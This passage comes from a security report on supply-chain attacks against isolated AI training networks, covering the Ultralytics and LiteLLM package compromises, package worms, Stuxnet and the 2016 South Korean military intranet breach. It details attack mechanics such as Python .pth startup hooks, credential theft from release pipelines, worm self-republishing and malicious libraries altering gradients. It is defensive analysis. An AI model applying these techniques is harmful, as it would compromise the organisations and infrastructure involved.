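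Policy D would have worked if the operators had built the library from the GitHub repository, but not if they had used the source archives on PyPI, because the attacker had tampered with those as well as the wheels.

A site that follows policy D also has to protect its own build cache. If machines that run unreviewed code shared a cache with the pipeline that builds signed software, that code could get into a signed package in the same way as at Ultralytics. This could happen without an internet connection. The simplest protection is to build releases without a cache, as Khan advises software maintainers in general.

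### What the payloads would have done offline

All four payloads needed internet access. Schulz and colleagues published the malicious code, so readers can work out what would have happened on an isolated x86-64 Linux server.

| Version | When the code ran | What it tried to do | Likely result offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | When a program created a YOLO model | Download a miner and start it | An error, and no working model |
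| 8.3.45 | On import | Send out environment variables and a list of files | No data sent, and the import continues |
| 8.3.46 | On import | Download a miner and start it | No miner, and the import continues |

The first two versions would probably have stopped the library from working offline. Their code downloaded the miner, marked the file as executable and launched it, but did not handle a failed download. One of these steps would have produced an error before the model finished loading. A brief offline test that created a YOLO model would have revealed the problem, although testers might have mistaken it for an ordinary bug. On a Linux server with an Arm processor, the code would have done nothing.

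Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 ran standard download commands and ignored the result, so the library would have kept working even if the download failed. Those commands normally print an error when they cannot reach a server, so an attentive engineer might have seen errors naming an unfamiliar website in a training log.

Even if the attacker had packed the miner into the library, it would have earned nothing on an isolated server, because a miner has to contact a mining pool, a server that assigns work and collects the results. The attack therefore fails the test of effect on a strictly air-gapped network, as the torchtriton theft would have. Where a network has a connected proxy, one that serves only packages would have blocked the miner, but a general web proxy might have fetched it from GitHub.

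Woodruff called Ultralytics "very lucky" that the attacker only installed a miner. A destructive payload would have carried the same valid attestations and could have worked offline.

### When the fixed version is also malicious

If an isolated site had copied 8.3.41 on the night of 4 December and learned the next day that it contained malware, the obvious response would have been to skip the usual admission delay and bring in the fixed version. For one hour, the supposed fix was 8.3.42, which also contained malware. Sites in a hurry to replace 8.3.41 were the most likely to fetch it in that hour, and an attestation check would have falsely reassured them.

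Waiting a little longer and then taking the latest release would not have been safe either. Two clean versions had come out in the meantime, but a site that took the latest release on the morning of 7 December could still have received the malicious 8.3.46.

When an attacker has just added malware to a package, as happened here, a site can usually recover without new software. Operators can remove the bad version and go back to the previous one, which is probably still on the mirror. They should then check the affected machines and replace any passwords or keys that the malware could have read. A security flaw in older versions is different, because only new code can fix it. Operators need to know which kind of problem they have before they waive the delay.

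If operators must import a release from a project that attackers have recently compromised, they should first find out whether the maintainers know how the attackers got in, have replaced their credentials, and have cleared their build caches. At midday on 5 December, Ultralytics had not done all of this. Operators can also compare the package with its repository. For version 8.3.42, this would have shown malicious changes in two Python files, one of which contained a mining server's address in plain text.

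## LiteLLM, 2026: stolen credentials and packages that spread themselves

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program use more than 100 large language models through a common format. Attackers put malicious versions of it on PyPI twice in 2026. In March they uploaded the files directly with a stolen API token, as the ultralytics attacker had done with versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. In October an attacker took control of the project's release pipeline, which built, signed and published the malware.

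Two of the three malicious versions ran as soon as someone started Python, even if no program used LiteLLM. A routine installation test could therefore infect a staging host before any file crossed the air gap.

### Why a LiteLLM server holds so many keys

The project also offers a server, often called an AI gateway, that a company can run for all its staff. Their programs send requests to the gateway, which forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider and tracks the cost. The gateway needs an account key for each provider and stores these keys in a database. An intruder who breaks into this server gets the keys to every account behind it, as Park explains in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments, according to its report *Three’s a Crowd* (2026).

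An isolated cluster doesn't need keys to outside AI services, but its engineers might still run LiteLLM in front of models hosted on the cluster. They might also have it installed without knowing, because some AI agent frameworks pull it in as a dependency.

### March: a security scanner and a stolen token

The March attack very probably began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner. On 19 March, an attacker published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. According to Datadog Security Labs (2026), the attacker also changed 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made step for running the scanner in a project's workflow. A tag is a label that its owner can move, so projects that had selected an older, safe version by its tag received malicious code the next time they ran a scan. That code searched for credentials in the workflow's memory and in the places where they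 are usually stored.

LiteLLM used Trivy in its automated security checks. Its *Security Update* (2026) says the project believes the attack originated with Trivy. Wiz cites stronger evidence, a PyPI advisory that identifies an API token exposed through Trivy as the root cause. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives the same explanation and attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

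On 24 March, the group uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build pipeline. Neither the source code on GitHub nor the official Docker image, which used a fixed list of dependencies, was compromised.

Accounts differ on when the compromised packages were available. LiteLLM says the first was uploaded at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes later. Wiz says they were available from about 8:30 to 11:25, while Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38. Because LiteLLM and Wiz nearly agree on the end time, a quarantine at about 11:20 is more likely. LiteLLM still told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check their systems.

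The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for cloud services and Kubernetes. It encrypted this data and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that did not belong to LiteLLM. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes two further stages, in which the malware spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a lasting backdoor.

FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI, and Snyk says the discovery began with a memory crash at the company. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that someone using the owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion of the attack as "not planned" and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. An isolated site that relied on the project's own pages for warnings could easily have missed the warning.

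The malicious releases were available only briefly, but Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that they may also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines.

### October: malware from the official pipeline

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the main changes. The project adopted Trusted Publishing, so there was no longer a long-lived PyPI token to steal. It also moved releases into a separate repository and began signing its Docker images.

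The October attacker got around all of this by taking over the accounts of people who could make releases. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack back to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI coding agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they had to revoke its keys, but they never revoked the master key.

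On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the agent system, where they found a GitHub access token. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's permissions. GitHub did not require a second login factor when the attacker used it. The attacker then ran workflows in internal repositories to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

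The attacker first tried to change the release repository through the normal approval process, to make it take source code from a malicious repository. When that failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could make a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the approval rule anyway.

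Version 1.107.0 came out on 21 October. Park gives these times for each channel:

| Channel | Available (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:40 to 13:23 | 1 h 43 min |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:47 to 13:51 | 2 h 4 min |
| Docker Hub | 11:47 to 14:20 | 2 h 33 min |

The Docker images were available longest because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. They were also easy to install by accident, because the general tags "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to malware for about two hours. LiteLLM had made its release tags on Docker Hub unchangeable, but a new version gets a new tag, and general tags have to change with each release.

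The security company Upwind reported the release first. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, but the number of infected machines is unknown, as with torchtriton.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes the malware's two parts. The first collected credentials, including the provider keys in a LiteLLM gateway's database, and sent them to www.litellm.dev, another address that only looked official. The second was a backdoor that checked a file on GitHub every hour for a server address, then downloaded and ran code from that server.

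LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days later. In November, according to its incident notices, it switched to a signing method that needs no stored key. This leaves no key to steal, but it would not have prevented the October attack, because the pipeline signed the malicious images automatically and the attacker never needed the key.

### Code that runs whenever Python starts

In *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, a Microsoft analysis, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) report that the October theft used Python's startup hooks, a normal feature of the language. When Python starts, it reads every file ending in .pth in the folder where it keeps installed packages. Most lines in these files name extra folders to search for code, but Python executes any line that begins with "import". At startup, Python also runs a module named sitecustomize if it finds one.

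Version 1.107.0 used both. It installed a 12-byte file, cook.pth, which contained only "import cook" and so ran the credential stealer in cook.py. The backdoor was in sitecustomize.py. In March, version 1.82.8 had also used a .pth file. According to StepSecurity, the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when someone started LiteLLM's gateway or a program imported the gateway's code.

The difference matters for software that people install but never use. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, a library for using the French AI company Mistral's models. A second LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026) explained that LiteLLM's users were safe because LiteLLM neither installed nor imported the library, and the malware ran only on import. If the malware had used a startup hook, it could have run on any machine with the library installed, even if no program imported it.

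Singh writes that the October malware ran when any Python process started on the machine. Park limits this to the Python environment that contained LiteLLM, which fits how Python works. Many developers give each project an environment with its own package folder, and Python reads the hooks only from the folders it is using. A separate environment therefore keeps the hook from starting in other projects, but it does not protect their files, because the malware can read anything the user can.

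What a staging host runs depends on how its operators handle a package:

| Action | Code from the package that can run |
|---|---|
| Download a wheel | None |
| Download a source distribution with pip | Its build code, which pip may run to find out what else the package needs |
| Install a wheel | Startup hooks, the next time Python starts in that environment |
| Import the package in a test | Startup hooks and the imported code |

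Pip is a Python program, so running it in an infected environment starts the malware. LiteLLM's March notice told users to check their version with "pip show litellm". On a machine with version 1.82.8, that command would normally have run the credential stealer again. Park therefore advises users to delete the October files before they reinstall anything with pip.

Startup hooks may also explain the crash at FutureSearch. If a hook starts a second copy of Python, that copy runs the hook and starts a third, and so on until the machine runs out of memory. This kind of crash does not require an internet connection, so an offline test might have exposed version 1.82.8 by accident.

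Operators can look for startup hooks without running anything, because a wheel is an archive that lists its files. A staging host could hold any wheel that contains a .pth file or a sitecustomize.py until someone has read that file. Some legitimate packages use .pth files, so the site would need a list of exceptions. This check would have stopped 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 but not 1.82.7.

### The staging host as a victim

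Malware that steals credentials from the staging host might find passwords for the systems that prepare transfers, or the key that signs the list of approved files.

The October backdoor would have been especially dangerous on such a machine. The attacker could have recognised that the files were waiting to enter an isolated network and altered one of them. If the same host also recorded the hashes, the attacker could have changed those to match. The altered file could have been unrelated to LiteLLM and carried a payload written for that particular network.

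Security scanners add to this risk. A site that checks incoming software with Trivy would probably run it on the staging host, where the scanner has to read every file. According to Datadog Security Labs, the malicious Trivy release also went out as Linux packages and container images, so operators could receive it without using GitHub. Operators may want to exempt a scanner from the admission delay, since an outdated one misses recent threats. It is better to delay the scanner program as usual and update only its list of known vulnerabilities every day.

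The staging host should do as little as possible. Operators can download wheels without installing them and tell pip to refuse source distributions. They can run scans and installation tests on a separate machine that holds no credentials, and erase that machine afterwards. Another machine, which never opens the packages, can record their hashes and sign the list.

A second staging host that independently downloads the same files would reveal tampering on the first, but it would not help if both hosts fetched the same malicious release.

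### Would the four policies have admitted LiteLLM's malware?

Under policy A, which copies everything automatically, whether a mirror picked up the compromised versions would have depended on when and how often it copied PyPI. A mirror that copied PyPI once a day, at a random time, would have had about a 3% chance of picking up the March versions if they were available for 40 minutes, and about a 7% chance of picking up the October version. A mirror that copied PyPI every hour would certainly have picked up version 1.107.0.

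Policy B, which requires approval and a pinned hash, would have failed only if someone had approved a malicious version within hours of its release. In October, the Docker images had valid signatures, which would have reassured the approver. Sites also have to pin container images by hash, because if an approved list had named only the "main-stable" tag, a transfer during the attack would have brought in the malware without a new approval.

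Comparing the October release with its source code would have shown several differences, not all of them significant. Singh found that the v1.107.0 tag on GitHub pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0. The source archive on PyPI matched a later state of the repository, apart from five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier, clean releases. The fifth file had one added line, which made the build tool include a folder named "cook". A reviewer used to small mismatches might not have looked further.

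Under policy C, a one-day admission delay would have kept out all three versions. LiteLLM planned to disclose security flaws on 27 October, six days after the attack, and was already giving its paying customers a version that fixed them. Other users then had to make the harder decision of whether to run software with publicly known flaws or quickly install a release from a company that attackers had just broken into. Waiting was less risky for an isolated site, unless it worried about attackers who were already inside.

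Policy D, rebuilding from reviewed source, would also have worked, because LiteLLM's public repository was clean in both attacks. Building from the October source archive on PyPI would not have produced the malware either, because the archive did not contain the "cook" folder. But a site that builds its own software needs a build pipeline, and many pipelines include a security scanner. Such a site could repeat the mistake that lost LiteLLM its PyPI token, which was running a compromised scanner where it could reach secrets.

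If any of these versions had entered an isolated cluster, the malware would probably have run there. The versions with startup hooks would have run most often, because a large training job starts Python on every server. On a strictly air-gapped network, the malware could not have sent out the credentials it stole, just as torchtriton could not have sent data out through DNS lookups, and the October backdoor could not have fetched any code.

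The March malware could still have spread through Kubernetes. An infected program that finds a Kubernetes token can use it to start containers on other servers, using only the internal network. But each container needs an image, so the malware could not have spread this way if it requested one that the internal registry did not have.

### Packages that republish themselves

TeamPCP moved from Trivy to LiteLLM by stealing credentials from one project and using them against the next. A package worm automates this process. When someone installs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for tokens that can publish other packages. It downloads those packages, adds a copy of itself to each, and publishes them under higher version numbers. The worm may then find more tokens on machines where the new versions are installed.

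Most of these worms have spread through npm, the main package index for JavaScript, where a package can include scripts that run during installation. One of them, CanisterWorm, appeared in March 2026, shortly before the attack on LiteLLM. The malicious version of mistralai was part of a larger attack in May, which researchers named "Mini Shai-Hulud". According to LiteLLM, the attack produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages.

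At least one worm in 2026 published packages with valid npm provenance, the equivalent of PyPI's attestations. A worm running inside a project's official release workflow can do this without breaking any cryptography, because it can request the same short-lived credentials as a normal release. Replacing long-lived tokens with Trusted Publishing makes it harder for a worm to spread from a developer's laptop, but not from the release workflow.

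### A worm inside an air gap

An isolated site can provide everything a worm needs to spread. Suppose the site's internal registry serves copies of outside packages alongside the site's own libraries. An engineer who maintains three of those libraries installs an infected npm package to build a dashboard for training runs, and keeps a publishing token on the same workstation.

Whether the worm can use that token depends on the worm's code. Npm's settings file stores each token next to the address of the registry that accepts it. A worm that reads both will publish to the internal registry, even if its author never thought about isolated networks. A worm that always contacts the public npm address should fail, but it could still reach the internal registry at some sites, which redirect the public address there so that engineers don't have to change their tools.

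Suppose it succeeds and publishes new versions of the three libraries. That night, the site's build pipeline installs one of them. The pipeline's token can publish every internal package, so by morning the worm is in all of them. Other engineers install the updates as usual because they come from colleagues, and the worm never needs a callback.

The site's mirror policy checks only packages that cross the border, so it could have stopped the original package but not the ones the worm creates inside the network. Policies B and C would probably have kept out the original if researchers had exposed the worm within days. Policy D would have removed a worm that was in the published package but not in its source. Lists of known malicious files don't help much against the internal packages, since each infected one is a new file with a hash that nobody outside has seen. If the internal pipeline signs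 what it builds, the infected packages will have valid signatures.

A site under policy D has the most to lose at this stage. It builds all of its software itself, so a worm on its build machines could get into every package on the network. In Thiergart and colleagues' design, the most sensitive machines run only tested, signed code. That rule should keep out a worm from an engineer's workstation, but perhaps not one that has infected the pipeline that produces the signed code.

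The most useful precaution is to deny publishing rights to machines that install unreviewed software. Engineers need only read access to the registry, and a separate pipeline can publish each library with a credential that works only for that library. A person can approve each release from a separate device, as LiteLLM normally required. The site can also delay admitting its own packages, though this helps only if someone is looking for malware during the delay.

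Administrators have to revoke the publishing tokens before deleting the infected packages, because any infected machine with a working token can publish them again. They can then use the registry's logs to find and remove every version published since the infection began, and rebuild the affected machines from older copies. They also have to check the software used for the repair, because an ordinary installation command could fetch an infected package from the site's own registry.

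## Two cases in which malware did enter isolated networks: Stuxnet and the South Korean military intranet

None of the package attacks from SolarWinds to LiteLLM targeted an isolated network, so their code is the only evidence of what they would have done inside one. Two other intrusions offer more direct evidence. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, was built to attack industrial equipment in Iran that had no internet connection. In 2016, hackers stole war plans from the South Korean military's internal network, which was supposed to be separate from the internet.

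### How Stuxnet spread without the internet

Stuxnet attacked programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run machinery such as motors and valves. Engineers program Siemens PLCs with a Windows application called Step 7. They connect a Windows computer to the PLC with a cable, load the program, and can then unplug the computer. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, these computers are often not on any network, and their users exchange files with other machines on removable drives.

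Stuxnet spread on USB drives. When someone plugged a drive into an infected computer, the worm copied itself onto it along with four specially made shortcut files. Because of a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed, the next Windows computer ran the worm as soon as a user viewed the drive's contents, even if they opened no files. The worm hid its files from view and deleted itself from a drive after that drive had infected three computers. This deletion slowed its spread and probably made it harder to discover.

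The other route was through the engineers' project files. A Step 7 project is a folder that holds the program and settings for a particular installation. Stuxnet added an encrypted copy of itself to the folder and altered one data file, so that Step 7 loaded the worm when an engineer next opened the project. It could also infect projects inside zip archives. It did not infect the example projects that come with Step 7 or any project that nobody had used for three and a half years.

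The earliest known version of Stuxnet spread only through project files. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, people could pass it on by carrying an infected project on a drive or emailing it to a colleague. Someone submitted a copy to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, more than two and a half years before the worm was discovered.

Once inside an organisation, Stuxnet also spread over the local network. ICS-CERT's *Primary Stuxnet Advisory*, a US government notice, lists shared folders, a flaw in Windows printing and the databases of another Siemens product among Stuxnet's routes. Infected computers on the same network compared versions, and any with an older copy replaced it with the newer one. Project files could carry updates too. The attackers could therefore have sent a new version to machines they could not contact directly.

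### The first infected companies

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it recorded the machine's name, its Windows domain and the time, and passed this history on to the next copy. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and used their histories to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran.

Symantec did not name the organisations. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified them from the domain names in the worm's records.

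| Company | Business | Initial infections |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group | Automation for power plants, oil and gas | July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | July 2009 |
| Probably Kalaye Electric | Development of uranium centrifuges | May 2010, on three computers |

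Kaspersky is confident about the first four. The domain name in the last case was only "kala", which could also refer to Kala Naft, another company under sanctions.

Most of these companies built or serviced control systems for other people's plants. They would have had project files and drawings from their customers, and their engineers had legitimate reasons to bring files to a site. The computer infected at Behpajooh in March 2010 changed its network address six days later, and Kaspersky suggests it was a laptop that only sometimes joined the company's network. An engineer whom the guards were expecting could carry an infected laptop or drive into a customer's site.

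The suppliers may also have been useful sources of information. Stuxnet collected details of the Step 7 projects it found, and the attackers infected the same computer at Foolad Technic twice. According to Kaspersky's records, the worm never left Neda, but it could still have gathered plans there.

It is less clear how the worm reached the suppliers. Symantec thinks that someone put the same infected USB drive into all three computers at the last company. Two of those infections were recorded 17 seconds apart, which is quick for moving a drive by hand. Kaspersky considers the roughly 12 hours between when the worm was compiled and when it reached Foolad Technic too short for a USB drive to have carried it there. Both arguments depend on the computers' clocks, which Symantec warns may have been wrong.

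### How it reached Natanz

Researchers have established how Stuxnet spread, where the known infections began and what equipment its payload attacked, but they have only inferred that a supplier carried it into Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. In a scenario that Symantec labels as speculation, an insider or a contractor with access to the plant brings the worm in, knowingly or not, perhaps on a removable drive. Kaspersky calls the supplier route "probably successful".

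*Iranian contractor named as Stuxnet* (2014) quotes Symantec analyst Liam O Murchu as saying that every sample the company had seen originated outside Natanz. This is good evidence against the idea that Stuxnet started inside the plant and escaped. It fits the supplier theory, but it does not show a copy entering the plant.

Even the identification of Natanz as the target is partly an inference. Kaspersky noted in 2014 that nobody knew for certain which site the attackers were targeting, and mentioned Fordow, another Iranian enrichment plant, as a possibility. The payload points strongly to centrifuges. One part of it was written for six groups of 164 devices, which Symantec suggests could be six cascades, or linked groups, of centrifuges. PCWorld's *First Stuxnet victims were five Iranian industrial automation companies* gives an estimate that the worm destroyed up to 1,000 centrifuges at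 Natanz. If that is roughly right, the worm must have got into the plant.

### A payload that needed no callback

Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, but it was meant to damage very few of them. On a computer with Step 7, it replaced the library that Step 7 uses to communicate with PLCs. It could then read the PLC's configuration and decide whether to attack:

1. The PLC had to be a particular Siemens model with a particular communications card.
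2. Its configuration had to list at least 33 frequency converters, devices that control the speed of a motor, from either Fararo Paya in Tehran or Vacon in Finland.
3. The malicious code on the PLC then watched the converters for about 13 days, to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz.
4. It raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz, and 15 minutes later the first attack was over and normal operation resumed.
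5. About 27 days later, it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz, waited 50 minutes and set it to 1,064 hertz. It then kept alternating between the two attacks, with about 27 days between them.

During an attack, Stuxnet replayed earlier frequency readings on the operators' screens, so the machines seemed to be running normally. It also suspended a part of the PLC's program that Symantec thinks may have handled emergency shutdowns. An engineer who used the infected computer to inspect the PLC's program would have seen the original version, because Stuxnet's replacement library hid the malicious code.

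The worm tried to contact its operators by checking for a connection to two Microsoft websites, then reporting to one of two servers, which could send back new code. Symantec found no case in which the attackers sent anything this way. The sabotage did not depend on this contact, because the attackers expected the target computer to have no route to the internet and put all the necessary code in the worm. SUNBURST, by contrast, could do almost nothing until its operators replied.

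Someone who controls malware remotely can look around the victim's network and decide what to do next, but Stuxnet's developers had to make those decisions before they released it. Symantec thinks they would have needed the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment for testing. It estimates that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. A second payload, for a larger Siemens PLC, was apparently never finished. It lacked a necessary function and could not run.

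More precise damage requires more preparation. Stuxnet had to wear out machines over months without their operators noticing. A payload that deletes every file it can reach also needs no callback, and it requires hardly any knowledge of the target.

### South Korea: an attack through the antivirus server

South Korea's military uses an intranet for its internal documents and communications and has separate access to the internet. The 2016 attack on the intranet began with the company that supplied the military's antivirus software.

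The New York Times' *North Korean Hackers Stole U.S.-South Korean Military Plans, Lawmaker Says* (2017) reports that the hackers broke into the supplier in 2015. South Korea's military prosecutors concluded that the hackers took and studied digital certificates and the software's source code. According to Choi's *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies*, they then entered the defence ministry's antivirus relay server, which was on the internet side. The certificates could have made malicious files look like the supplier's own, and the source code could have revealed weaknesses in the software. The published findings do not settle whether the hackers used them in these ways.

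This relay server was well suited to spreading malware. Softpedia's *South Korea's Military Cyber Command Suffers Embarrassing Hack* reports that it served more than 20,000 military computers. Antivirus software usually runs with high privileges, and computers accept its updates automatically and often. In August 2016, the hackers used the server to infect military computers connected to the internet.

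From there, prosecutors found, the malware crossed to the intranet at a point where the two networks met, in the Defense Integrated Data Center, which handles information from the army, navy and air force. It infected servers as well as office computers. The defence ministry counted 3,200 infected machines, including one used by the defence minister, and dated the attack to 4 August, according to Stars and Stripes' *N. Korea denies involvement in cyberattack against South's military* (2016). About 700 of the 3,200 were on the intranet. It is less clear for those 700 than for the machines on the internet side whether the malware arrived as an antivirus update.

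South Korea blamed North Korea because some of the attackers' addresses were in a part of China that North Korean hackers had used before and the malware resembled theirs. The US Treasury later linked an intrusion into the ministry's intranet to Andariel, a North Korean group, as C4ISRNET's *WannaCry hackers face sanctions from Treasury Department* (2019) reports. North Korea denies responsibility.

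### The intranet was not air-gapped

South Korea's military intranet had no air gap at the time of the attack. It was normally separate from the internet, but a network connection linked the two, and both the malware and the stolen documents could cross it.

Accounts differ on how the intranet became connected to the internet. According to investigators cited by The New York Times, someone had linked the two by mistake during maintenance. In a lawsuit filed in October 2017, the government instead said that the military's network contractor and the antivirus supplier had connected servers on the two networks that they should have kept apart. That sounds more like a fault in how the system was built than a brief mistake. In August 2020, a Seoul court rejected the government's claim for 5 billion won, so the lawsuit did not establish the government's version.

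When officials discovered the attack, they were apparently unaware of the connection and at first said that the relay server had never been directly connected to the intranet. Security Affairs' *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month* quotes Kim Jin-pyo, a member of the parliamentary defence committee, who thought for this reason that the hackers were unlikely to have taken sensitive data from the intranet. About two months later, the ministry confirmed that the hackers had compromised classified material, as Stars and Stripes' *N. Korea suspected of hacking S. Korean military's cyber command* (2016) reports.

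The officials had relied on an incorrect network plan. In *A Study on the hacking countermeasures in Military security* (2017), Kim, who worked at army headquarters, and Park call for the military to give up its "blind faith" in the internal network. Among other measures, they recommend tighter security where the defence network meets the internet and closer control of outside contractors.

### What the hackers took

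Most of what is public about the stolen documents comes from Rhee Cheol-hee, a lawmaker on the defence committee, who cited unnamed defence officials in October 2017. He put the total at 235 gigabytes. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea stole classified data* lists what he said it included:

- Operational Plan 5015, the latest joint plan with the United States for a full-scale war with North Korea
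- Operational Plan 3100, for responding to smaller attacks by the North
- contingency plans for South Korea's special forces
- information about important military facilities and power plants

Rhee said that nearly 300 of the documents were confidential, a lower level of classification, and that nobody knew whether the hackers had also obtained top secret material. More than a year after the attack, the military had not identified the contents of 182 of the 235 gigabytes. The ministry declined to comment on his account. It had earlier acknowledged only that the hackers took some classified information.

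The volume matters for an AI developer because a connection that could carry these documents could also have carried the weights of a large model. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 240 gigabytes, which would take a little over five hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second.

### Admission, execution and effect

Unlike the package attacks, these two cases can be judged largely by what happened.

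| Test | Stuxnet at Natanz | South Korean intranet |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Very probably passed, by an uncertain route | Passed, over a network connection |
| Execution | Very probably passed | Passed, on about 700 computers |
| Effect | Probably passed, with up to 1,000 centrifuges destroyed | Passed, with 235 gigabytes reported stolen |

Of the two cases, only Stuxnet involved a real air gap. It shows that well-prepared malware can achieve its purpose without an outside connection, so an air gap cannot be relied on to stop an attack once the malware is inside. It would have stopped SUNBURST and the data theft by the fake torchtriton package, which both needed a connection.

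Stuxnet also spread by routes that policies A to D don't cover. Those policies decide which software packages a mirror accepts, but a Step 7 project is an engineer's own work, and a USB drive can carry the worm without anyone intending to bring in software. Researchers similarly bring scripts, configuration files and datasets into an isolated training cluster, and some of these can run code when opened. If such files enter by a separate route, perhaps because the sender is a trusted colleague, even the strictest package rules will not apply to them.

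Border checks would have had trouble with Stuxnet even if applied to every file, because some of its drivers carried a valid signature made with a certificate stolen from the chip company Realtek. The certificate authority revoked the certificate only in July 2010, after the worm was discovered. Delaying the admission of files would not have worked either, because the worm was discovered about a year after the first known sample of its main version appeared.

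In the Korean case, a mirror would have made no difference as long as the network connection existed. If the intranet had been strictly isolated and administrators had carried in antivirus updates by hand, policies A and B would probably still have let in updates that the hackers had tampered with, since the files would have come from an approved supplier and might have carried a valid signature. Policy C could also have failed, because with a 21-day delay, a file released on 4 August would have entered on 25 August, before anyone discovered the attack in September. Few sites would delay antivirus updates that long anyway. Policy D would have required the supplier's source code, which the hackers had but an ordinary customer would not.

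The malware could therefore have entered a strictly isolated intranet, but it could not have sent the documents out. The air gap would probably have stopped this theft, though not sabotage by malware that entered the same way.

### Finding a connection that is not on the plan

An isolated network can lose its air gap unintentionally. Newsweek's *Alarm sounded over major North Korean hacks* describes a later South Korean example, an attack that began in November 2022. Hackers got into a company's intranet from its public network while a security program was switched off for a network test, and sent important data from six computers to cloud servers abroad.

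Malware that keeps trying to contact its attacker can exploit such a lapse even after earlier attempts have failed. The backdoor in LiteLLM 1.107.0, for example, checked for instructions every hour. A copy on an isolated cluster would have achieved nothing while the air gap held, but a mistaken connection lasting one afternoon would have given it several chances to receive them. Network operators therefore need to remove malicious packages from an isolated network even if the payloads cannot currently work there.

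Operators can also search for unknown connections, for example by having machines inside the network keep trying to contact an outside server that the operators control. If a message arrives, a connection exists. To imitate an attacker, the test should try DNS as well as ordinary web traffic and run from many parts of the network. In South Korea, the connection was between particular servers in a data centre, so a test from an office computer might have missed it.

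A test of this kind cannot prove that no connection exists, since it covers only the routes tested. Somebody also has to compare the cables and network settings with the plan, especially after maintenance. Servers that distribute updates need the closest inspection, because they often have a counterpart on the internet side that needs the same files, and a technician may connect the two to avoid carrying files between them by hand.

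## What a compromised package could do inside an isolated training cluster

Stuxnet did its damage without contacting its operators, but its developers had to design it for one kind of plant. A malicious machine-learning library would need much less preparation. It would run inside the training job with the job's permissions, so it could usually read the training data, change the model's weights and write to the files where the job saves its work.

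None of the package attacks from SolarWinds to LiteLLM used this kind of access to interfere with a training run. The evidence that such interference could work comes from researchers who attacked mostly small models of their own.

### Lost checkpoints and interrupted runs

The crudest attack is to delete data. Large training jobs regularly save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model that let the job restart after a failure. A library that can write checkpoints can often delete or overwrite them too.

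A compromised library that occasionally crashed the training job might not alert the operators the way mass deletion would. Hardware in very large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed server can halt a training run of several weeks, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST. The crashes would be easy to cause and could waste a lot of computing time before anyone suspected an attack, though how operators would react is conjecture.

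The obvious protection is to keep checkpoints in storage where the training job can add files but cannot change or delete old ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed widely used security standards and found that they do not sufficiently cover checkpoint integrity. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

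### Wrong results without an error message

A library could also let the run finish but make the model worse. For example, it might alter some of the gradients, the values the training software uses to adjust each weight. Researchers would probably blame their data or settings, and might abandon a good idea because the experiment seemed to fail.

In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a program for training and running models. Extensions normally make training faster or add support for new chips, so they get direct access to the numbers in memory. This one could change gradients just before the training software applied them. The attacks described in the paper include two that need no contact with the outside. One disturbs selected weights to keep the model from learning properly, and the other changes the labels of training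 examples from a chosen group.

Data centers already defend against chips that silently give wrong answers. Guo and Tomlinson list software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. Repeating a calculation on a second chip can expose a faulty chip but not a compromised library, because both chips would run the same malicious code.

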